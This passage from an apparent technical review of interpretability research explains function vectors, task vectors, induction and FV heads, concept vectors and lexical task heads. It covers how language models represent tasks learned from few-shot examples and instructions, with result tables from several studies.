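Substituting one equation into the other gives 2v = 0, so the shift would be zero and every word would be its own opposite. No fixed shift between word vectors can do the task, yet one function vector does it in both directions. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles such as the days of the week, where seven equal shifts would have to add up to zero. With a function vector for "next item", GPT-J still output "Monday" for "Sunday" and "a" for "z".

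The effect also depends on the query. For South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log probability of the first part of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "Johannesburg" by 4.2. London gained only 1.3, even though "London" is among the top words when the output layer decodes the vector directly. Todd and colleagues also built artificial vectors that decode to the same distribution over the whole vocabulary as the real ones. On capitals, the artificial vector scored 29.0% and the real one 83.2%.

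The function vector thus seems to select a task that other parts of the model carry out, so we can't infer how many components the task needs from the 2% of heads used to construct it.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If tasks correspond to directions, it may be possible to combine them by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues gave the model lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first. They then computed

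capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

The subtraction is meant to remove "copy" and "first", leaving "capital" and "last". They compared this composed vector's accuracy with that of a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's accuracy when given ten examples. The scores below include all queries, without the earlier filter.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, extracted | Llama 2 70B, composed |
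|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals did better than prompting with ten examples, but the one for French barely worked. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may be separate mechanisms that a sum of vectors can trigger together.

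A composed vector can score low in the table because the vector arithmetic failed or because even the extracted vector triggers the task poorly. French in Llama 2 70B is an example of the second case. Both vectors were poor at triggering translation of the last item, but the composed one did at least as well as the extracted one, as it did on all eight tasks in the study. The arithmetic failed for capitals in Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector scored 73% and the composed one only 37%. Composition does not improve steadily with model size, since GPT-J is the smallest of the three models and composed capitals better than the 13B model did.

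### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently found a similar effect without selecting any heads. Its task vector is the whole residual-stream state at a single token. Other researchers had already used "task vector" for the difference between two sets of model weights, a separate technique.

Hendel and colleagues wanted to know whether in-context learning has two stages. In the first, the early layers would compress the examples S into a vector θ. In the second, the later layers would apply θ to the query x:

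output for examples S and query x = f(x; θ(S))

An ordinary run cannot settle this, because the final arrow can attend to both the examples and the query in every layer. To separate the two stages, the researchers first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the state at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the real query without the examples, such as "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one. The saved state contains no information about corn, but the later layers can still read "Corn" at its own position.

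Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer was in the middle of the network regardless of model size. Accuracy fell sharply on some tasks. Compared with using examples, GPT-J's accuracy at changing letters to lower case fell from 100% to 46%, and the smallest model's accuracy at translating English into French fell from 60% to 28%.

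The model also usually followed the injected task vector when the prompt contained examples of a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense, a vector for "-ing" forms made the model produce "-ing" forms 95% of the time. In the other two conflicts that Hendel and colleagues tested, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. This is stronger evidence of the vector's effect than success on a query without examples, because the vector had to override examples of another task.

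These results seem at odds with the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues obtained by adding an average of the whole stream, but the interventions differed. Hendel and colleagues replaced the arrow's state and chose the best layer using separate data. Todd and colleagues added to the existing state and always used layer 9 for that comparison. On opposites alone, adding the average at layer 12 raised accuracy to 24.3%, so the choice of layer explains at least part of the gap.

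A task vector is the whole state at one token, so its success does not show which components supplied the task information. A function vector comes from named heads, so it gives more information about the source and is closer to a circuit. Despite this difference, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two behaved similarly in Qwen3 models, though it could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 without examples.

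### The task vector as a single example

Neither method explains how several examples become one vector, or why later layers can use it. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that an injected task vector works like a single example in the prompt, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples. They call this the linear combination conjecture.

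Their argument uses a simplified transformer with no MLP layers and with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns matches into weights summing to one. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = Wxᵢ. The matrix W changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to estimate it from the examples. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one attention layer can do this by forming, up to a constant, the estimate

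W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and predicting W′x for a new input x. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on W, and each example contributes one term.

Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between each x and y to stand for the arrow. They proved that the training loss has critical points at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples to the arrow tokens. The sum has an input part and an output part:

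x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

The trained models learned weights with this structure. When a researcher injects the pair (x̄, ȳ) into a prompt that has only a query, the model has a single example to learn from. Its estimate becomes W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one. For any input x, the output is ȳ multiplied by the number x̄ᵀx, so all outputs lie along one direction. The estimate from the original examples could have rank up to n.

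In this simplified model, the arrow tokens improve predictions only when training randomly drops tokens, because the weighted sums then preserve information about examples that the model has lost. Large language models often train without such dropout. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation have a similar disruptive effect, though this is more speculative than the algebra.

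### Mappings that a single vector should fail to learn

The theory makes a testable prediction about tasks that swap two things. Let W = abᵀ be a rank-one matrix that sends x to y and also sends y to x, with neither vector zero. Every output of W is a multiple of a, so x and y both are. Applied to any multiple of a, W only multiplies it by the number c = bᵀa. Hence

y = cx and x = cy, so x = c²x and c = 1 or c = −1

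The matrix can copy a vector (y = x) or reverse its sign (y = −x), but it cannot swap any other pair.

Dong and colleagues turned this into tasks for language models by mixing each mapping with its inverse. A prompt for changing case might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", with "d" as the correct answer. They gave Llama-7B either ten examples or a task vector extracted from ten examples.

| Pair | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Examples, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
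|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| "Go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |

Changing case gives the clearest result. The model was perfect with examples, and the vector worked well in each direction separately, but on a mixture of the two directions the vector was close to chance. The model usually gave the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The French and past-tense results are weaker evidence, because the model also did badly when it saw examples. Copying and opposites were exceptions, as the theory predicts. Vectors for copying scored 98%, and vectors for opposites scored 73%, compared with 83% for opposites with examples. Dong and colleagues treat opposites as the case y = −x.

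The rank-one limit, however, is an analogy for what happens in a real model rather than a bound on it. If all outputs lay along one direction, a task vector could not give "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan unless the two answers shared that direction. Task vectors do well on capitals, so the later layers must supply much of the mapping, which fits the evidence Todd and colleagues found for nonlinear processing after injection.

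The failure on mixed tasks also has a simpler explanation. A vector from a prompt that mixes the two directions might blend "make upper case" and "make lower case" without specifying which applies to a given letter. Opposites would not have this problem because one instruction covers both directions. This explanation still assumes that examples combine by addition, but it does not need the rank-one argument. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

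The same study also compared task vectors with ordinary examples. In Llama-13B, task vectors without any examples averaged 72.3% across five groups of tasks, about the same as two ordinary examples (72.9%). On linguistic tasks they reached 85%, against 56% for one ordinary example. If the vector acts as a single example, it is an unusually good one, which is plausible because it combines ten examples. The theory also suggests injecting vectors at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, but with four examples this raised the average by only one percentage point over injecting at the last arrow.

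### How examples combine in real models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the idea of a weighted sum on function vectors in full-sized models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They computed a separate function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many. To isolate the contribution of the i-th example, they blocked attention so that the last token could see only that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as

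v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so that each weight belongs to a position in the prompt. The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. When the researchers injected the rebuilt vector, it kept most of the original's effect. The result supports the claim that examples combine approximately by addition. It does not test whether the sum then works like a single example, since the later layers could use it in some other way.

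In ordinary prompts, the heads that form the vector mostly give more weight to later examples. The researchers built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In a capitalisation task, for instance, an input that is already in capitals also fits the rule "copy the input". The heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples. This extra attention disappeared when the researchers replaced the attention keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones, so the relevant difference is in the keys.

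Some of the preference develops through attention from examples to earlier examples, since blocking that attention weakened the preference but did not remove it. Restoring the usual queries and keys improved the vectors more consistently than restoring the values, which suggests that context mainly changes how much weight each example receives. A sum can therefore describe the final vector well, even though the model does not set the weights by simple addition.

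### Vectors that adapt to the input

A fixed vector has a further limit, because it adds the same thing whatever the input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show what this omits. For any head at any token, the output u in the presence of examples satisfies

u = wu′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to the other tokens, and b is what the examples contribute to its output. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, then w = 0.3, and the head scales u′ down to 30% before adding b. Adding a function vector produces a shift but does not scale anything down.

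The identity is exact, but w and b differ from one input to the next. Xiong and colleagues found them stable enough within a task to average, and applied the averaged scaling and shift to every head, at all layers and at matching positions in new prompts. Across four models and eight tasks, this did better overall than task vectors or function vectors. On simple word tasks, where task vectors already recover much of the benefit of examples, it matched or exceeded the best of the earlier methods. The method has an advantage in this comparison because it changes the whole network rather than one token at one layer. In causal tests, however, the researchers found that only a few places were important, and that these differed from task to task.

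## Which attention heads carry the task, and whether they do so in every format

The heads that supply a function vector are a few percent of a model's attention heads, and researchers choose them by testing the model on prompts that contain examples. An older explanation attributes in-context learning mainly to different heads, called induction heads. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and reaches "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace". In the Mary-and-John circuit, induction heads help detect that "John" occurs twice.

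Induction heads could also help with a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". At the last arrow, they would attend to the words after the earlier arrows, which indicate what kind of answer to expect. But copying alone would produce "cold" or "small" instead of the correct answer, "slow".

### Induction heads and FV heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with FV heads, the heads whose outputs make up function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, so that repetition was the only pattern in the sequence. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. To find FV heads, they used the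 causal test that Todd and colleagues introduced.

The top 2% of heads by function vector (FV) score and the top 2% by induction score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap between the two sets, and the others had 5–15%. The scores were still related. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on FV score.

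Because of this correlation, ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors (FV heads). Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations of each head type while leaving the top 2% of the other type intact. They then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to select heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads under this rule reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of ablating FV heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

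The comparison somewhat favours FV heads because their score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, while the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. The stronger finding is therefore that larger models can lose many induction heads and still perform these tasks with reasonable accuracy.

The term "FV head" may cover more than one type of head. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate heads in three models from the open Pythia family into writers and cancellers. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small oppose each other in a similar way.

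### Why earlier studies favoured induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of metric. Earlier studies used an in-context learning (ICL) score, which measures how much the model's loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token.

Yin and Steinhardt use the term "token-loss difference" for how much a longer context helps a model predict ordinary text, to distinguish it from the ability to infer a task from examples. Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, so a head that copies repetitions can probably improve the score without helping the model infer a task. In models with more than 345 million parameters, token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on FV heads, although this gap narrowed in larger models. Few-shot accuracy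 depended more on FV heads. Earlier ablations also did not separate the overlapping heads, and some early studies used very small models.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from ablating FV heads largely levelled off after the early part of the text, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing. In a model that gained layers during training and another that reuses some of its layers, induction heads mattered more than FV heads for predicting later tokens. But in all three models tested, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did.

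### From induction head to FV head

Induction heads may still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

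They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex FV mechanism. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and continued to rise as FV heads developed. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every FV head.

Alternatively, these heads may do induction and something else at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because ablating FV heads without high induction scores still hurts accuracy. That result shows that heads can contribute without doing much induction, but not what happened inside the heads whose scores fell. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether FV heads still develop.

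### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also describe the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the function-vector method to such instructions. With no example answers to shuffle, they replaced the instruction with text unrelated to the task, such as a Wikipedia passage of similar length and probability. They then looked for heads whose usual output under the real instruction restored the correct answer.

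The resulting vectors raised accuracy on queries without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only 4 heads in Llama-3.1 8B and 7 in Llama-3.2 3B. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average.

Instruction heads had lower individual causal scores than example heads, which suggests that the model spreads the task over more heads when it reads an instruction. Using instruction heads to build vectors from examples also worked better than using example heads to build vectors from instructions. Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually helped more than adding only one. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come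 from a stronger intervention.

### Concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented the same examples in different formats. They tested seven concepts, including opposites, categories and causes, in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice prompts that the model answers with a letter.

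Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama-3.1 70B, even across concepts. The difference between formats remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer does not explain it.

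The researchers also looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they measured the similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal pattern, with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all others. The sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector.

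Concept-vector heads were mostly different from FV heads, though they were in similar layers. The top 20 of each kind shared no heads in Llama-3.1 70B, one in each of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, and four in Qwen2.5 7B. The overlap was greater further down the rankings. In Llama-3.1 8B, the top 100 of each kind shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts with three examples of a concept, then two of translation into French, then a new word. The models tended to continue translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the concept. For "salty", Llama-3.1 70B initially gave 49% probability to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to the opposite, "sweet". The table gives the largest increase in probability after adding a vector for opposites.

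| Prompts used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French word, "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the language or layout of their source prompts as well as the task. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so these vectors seem to contain a general signal for translation or foreign languages. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across all the concepts, but their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors when the formats matched.

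Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching did not select the heads they come from. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce one. Their stable representation is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on them for these tasks.

### What a right angle between vectors leaves open

Opiełka and colleagues argue that a task direction shared by all formats should be visible in the cosine similarity. A large format component can hide it, however. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a task part t and a format part f, with all the parts at right angles and f three times as long as t. The similarity is then

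same task, different formats: t² / (t² + f²) = 1/10

different tasks, same format: f² / (t² + f²) = 9/10

Vectors for the same task would be nearly at right angles between formats, and vectors for different tasks would have a similarity of 0.90 within a format, as in Llama-3.1 70B, even though every vector for a task contained the same task component t. The measured angles therefore cannot rule out a shared task component, though this arithmetic does not show that the model works this way.

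Patching across formats suggests the heads do pass on some shared information. In Llama-3.1 70B, the researchers inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. Moving a single head's output from multiple-choice to open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Three of the five most effective heads were among the usual top five FV heads, and none were among the top five concept-vector heads.

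The reverse experiment worked poorly, with a maximum effect of 0.02 from open-ended English to multiple choice. The model also uses partly different FV heads for different formats. Among the ten strongest heads for each format, three were common to all three formats, but six were specific to multiple choice.

### Changing only the wording

Results differ for smaller changes of format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task. For opposites, these included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Each wording can supply a vector for the other seven, which gives 56 transfers per task in each model and 4,032 in total.

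Most vectors lost little accuracy on a new wording. The table gives some results for the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, using the best layer and vector strength for each.

| Task | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Transfer between styles, for example from a question to a formula, worked about as well as transfer within a style. Nadaf concludes that the vectors contain an abstract instruction independent of wording, which seems to contradict the results with multiple-choice prompts.

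The size of the format change probably explains much of the conflict. Nadaf's prompts are all open-ended and in English, so the model never has to compare options or answer in another language. Opiełka and colleagues used the same patching method across formats, and the maximum effect was 0.41 when patching from open-ended French to open-ended English, compared with 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English.

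Nadaf's test prompts also name the task, as in "The opposite of hot is", so a vector may only need to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. Within each model, steering tended to work better on tasks the model already did well without it (r = 0.72–0.87). In the ambiguous prompts, by contrast, the vector had to counteract recent examples of translation.

The extraction methods also differ. Opiełka and colleagues sum the outputs of selected heads, as in the original function-vector method. Nadaf subtracts the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them, using the same wording for both. The subtraction should remove much of what the wording contributes, while a sum of head outputs keeps it. Extraction is therefore a plausible second cause, but testing this would require using both methods on the same prompts, including multiple-choice ones.

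Nadaf also found that the angle between two vectors predicted very little about transfer. Once he accounted for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Vectors at right angles may therefore have similar effects. The unwanted French words and brackets are better evidence that format matters, because they appear in the model's output.

### Steering without a decodable answer

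Nadaf had expected steering to fail where the answer was missing from the model's intermediate activations. He looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers. He counted a task as decodable if the correct token was among the ten most likely in more than 10% of cases at the best layer, and as steerable if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy.

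| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the output layer could not decode the answer. The reverse happened in only three, all in Mistral models. The largest gap was for naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where steering reached 96.0% accuracy and the logit lens 4.7%. The vectors decoded mostly to unrelated tokens, even when steering with them gave more than 90% accuracy.

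The main comparison applies the logit lens to runs without steering. If the answer does not appear in those runs, the model may simply not have started the task, so it is not surprising that a vector can make it compute the answer later.

Scoring may also explain part of the gap. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually up to five, whereas the logit lens covers only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so an answer that comes immediately should be decodable there. But after steering, the correct capital was among the top ten tokens in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer of the base Llama model. The successful answers probably came after the first generated token or began with a token form the test did not count.

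Nadaf trained a decoder with more capacity, a small neural network, on the activations and compared it with one trained on shuffled labels to check that it was not just guessing common answers. The decoder recovered the missing answer in five of the ten cases. This is good evidence that the logit lens can miss a successful intervention, but weaker evidence that the information is absent from the activations.

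### Heads that describe the task in words

The logit lens decodes the outputs of some attention heads to words that describe the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these lexical task heads in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, the output of one head in layer 16 decodes to "cities" when the model names capitals and to "companies" when it names a product's maker. The outputs of other heads decode to "opposite" or "reverse" when the model gives opposites.

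Yang and colleagues counted a head as carrying the task if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its ten most likely words was on a list of words for the task. They identified these heads separately for prompts with instructions and prompts with examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

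The heads also affect the answer. The researchers recorded the heads' average outputs, scaled them, and inserted them into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not produce the same gain.

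Adding examples to the prompt activated more lexical heads and strengthened their outputs, which was associated with higher accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks. Amplifying these heads also corrected the model's answers to some prompts it had failed. In those cases, more of the heads that retrieve candidate answers produced the right one, which suggests that the lexical heads direct retrieval.

An ambiguous example can activate the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. Prompts with this example activated the heads for a product's country more strongly and the heads for its producer less strongly.

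In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, lexical task heads were largely different from the top 20 FV heads. The selection methods may exaggerate this difference. Yang and colleagues choose lexical task heads separately for each task but choose FV heads by their average effect across many tasks, so the FV list could leave out a head that matters for only one task. The logit lens also favours heads whose outputs resemble words. The choice of words is partly subjective, although word lists from several language models gave similar heads.

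### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

In a classification task such as sorting film reviews, a model must identify the possible answers, "positive" and "negative", and choose the one that fits each review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call these two jobs task recognition and task learning, and found separate heads for them.

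Their scores use the directions in the residual stream that raise the logit of each label. Let a be a head's output, P the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, u the direction for the correct label and u′ the direction for a wrong one. Then

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of aᵀ(u − u′) over the wrong labels / ‖Pa‖

A head that raises both "positive" and "negative" can have a high recognition score but a learning score near zero. The learning score is high when a head mainly raises the correct label above the other.

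The researchers ablated the top 3% of each kind of head, mostly in Llama-3 8B, on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model usually still chose a valid label but was more often wrong.

Changing the examples gave further evidence. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, ablating the learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", ablating the original recognition heads had much less effect than before.

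Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads. Ablating the induction heads also made the model give invalid labels, which seems to conflict with the small effect that Yin and Steinhardt found. But Yang, Cho and Inoue did not exclude FV heads from this ablation, and their tasks depend heavily on knowing a fixed set of labels.

The type of task also determined which heads were better for steering. In classification, vectors from recognition heads restored most of the few-shot accuracy without any examples in the prompt. Vectors from learning heads worked better when the model had to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed list of answers. A function vector's success on one-word answers may therefore be weak evidence of which heads matter for longer text.

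### How many task representations coexist

Several heads can write along the same direction, so a task can use different heads without using different representations. The evidence for separate directions is clearest for function vectors and concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues found that these are at right angles even within one format. FV heads and lexical task heads are mostly different heads, and both can introduce a task, but it is less clear how far their outputs share a direction.

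Language models therefore seem to have at least two task representations, and probably more. Lexical task heads and concept-vector heads are both stable across formats, but only the lexical heads have much effect when the prompt does not suggest a task, so they are probably different groups. The instruction heads that Davidson and colleagues found may be a third group, since few of them are important for example prompts, whereas most lexical heads are important for both instructions and examples. Heads from any of these groups might perform recognition or learning, so these do not count as additional representations.

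It is also uncertain whether the representations work together. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect a task that FV heads then execute, or that they may be a rarely needed backup. Ablating each group alone and then both together could help distinguish these explanations. If concept-vector heads are a backup, removing them should have a much larger effect when the FV heads are also removed.

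## Where in the prompt and at what depth the task is represented

Function vectors and task vectors come from activations at the last token before the answer. A model could also represent the task at tokens in the few-shot examples, or build up that representation over several layers. Researchers have tested this by copying activations from different tokens and layers into other prompts.

### Decodable at most tokens, transferable at few

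In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, researchers at Google DeepMind compared two tests of whether the activation at a token represents the task. Their prompts consisted of examples such as "Q: Germany A: Berlin", so the same formatting tokens ("Q", "A", the colons and the line breaks) recurred in every example. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 simple tasks a prompt contained from the activation at one token. They also copied that activation onto the matching token of a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then performed the task. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models.

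The classifiers could identify the task at almost every token, but the task transferred reliably only from the colon just before the answer. Function vectors extracted separately at each token showed the same pattern in Qwen3.

The final colon has an advantage in this comparison because the model produces its answer there, while a vector injected at an earlier token can affect the answer only through attention. The researchers also moved activations between different tokens. In Qwen3, activations from the final colon could restore some tasks even when injected at other tokens, and activations from the colon after "Q" were partly effective at the final colon. The weak results at other tokens thus seem to depend partly on what those tokens contain, as well as on their distance from the answer.

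When tested at the final colon, a classifier trained only on the other formatting tokens was always right for most tasks and right 75–81% of the time for list operations, such as reversing the order of the words. The final colon therefore seems to keep the signal that identifies the task and add something that lets the later layers perform it.

For 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, and their improvement roughly matched the model's own. The two exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting how many of three words are colours and counting how many are fruits. On these, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy at every model size, even with 32 examples. Qwen3 had trouble with the same counting tasks, and also with English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words.

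The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that one vector may not restart this tracking. This explanation is less convincing for picking the first word. They also raise the possibility that overwriting the colon's activation erases what earlier layers had already computed there about the new query.

A few tokens in an instruction may also carry most of the task information. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) combined activations from the instruction "Give me the capital city" into one vector and injected it into a prompt containing only a country. Using activations from three hand-picked tokens gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for a rough weighting by position. But the hand-made selection reached only about 5.9% in a chat-formatted Llama model, so the choice of tokens may be specific to one prompt.

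### Answers with several parts

The DeepMind researchers also tested longer answers. Some prompts repeated one task, such as giving the opposites of three words. Others mixed tasks. For example, "upper, Greece, artists" required "lower, Athens, artistes" (an opposite, a capital and a French translation). A vector from the final colon worked to some extent for repeated tasks and list operations, although accuracy fell over successive words. In mixed tasks, it restored little beyond the first part of the answer.

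To look for the later parts, the researchers injected either the vector from the colon or a vector from the matching comma in a prompt with eight examples at the commas in the answer. The table gives accuracy on the word immediately after the comma and on any remaining words.

| Model | Next word, colon vector | Next word, comma vector | Remaining words, comma vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
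| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

The models apparently form a usable representation of each part of a mixed task just before they need it, so the task is spread across token positions even when each part depends largely on one token. But the comma vectors were less effective than vectors for single tasks, and the researchers suggest that a full representation may need information from both the colon and the comma.

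### Replacing one token or all the examples

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that a single token can transfer a task. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one task and replaced some of its activations with averages from ten prompts for another task. An attempt succeeded if the model then gave the correct answer for the other task. The eight tasks, which included capitalising a word, repeating it and giving its opposite, made 56 ordered pairs.

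Replacing the activation at the last token of the final example did not transfer the task in any of the model's 28 layers, and neither did replacing the activation at the first token of the query. Yet from layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation at the last example token with 100% accuracy.

Replacing the activations at every token of the five examples at layer 8 worked much better for some pairs. When Cheng and Zhang moved activations from capitalising prompts into prompts for repeating a word, the model capitalised the query in 96% of 50 trials (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Replacing activations only at the example outputs gave 94%, and replacing them only at the inputs gave 0%. The effect was strongest at layer 8, about 30% of the way through the network. By layer 12, the success rate had fallen to 30%. In smaller tests of three other models,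 with ten trials each, the best transfer rates ranged from 40% to 90%, also at about 30% depth.

This pair is far from typical. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% across all 56 pairs, with ten trials per pair, but the entries in their full table average about 12%. Seven pairs reached at least 50%. Activations for giving opposites did not transfer to any of the other seven tasks.

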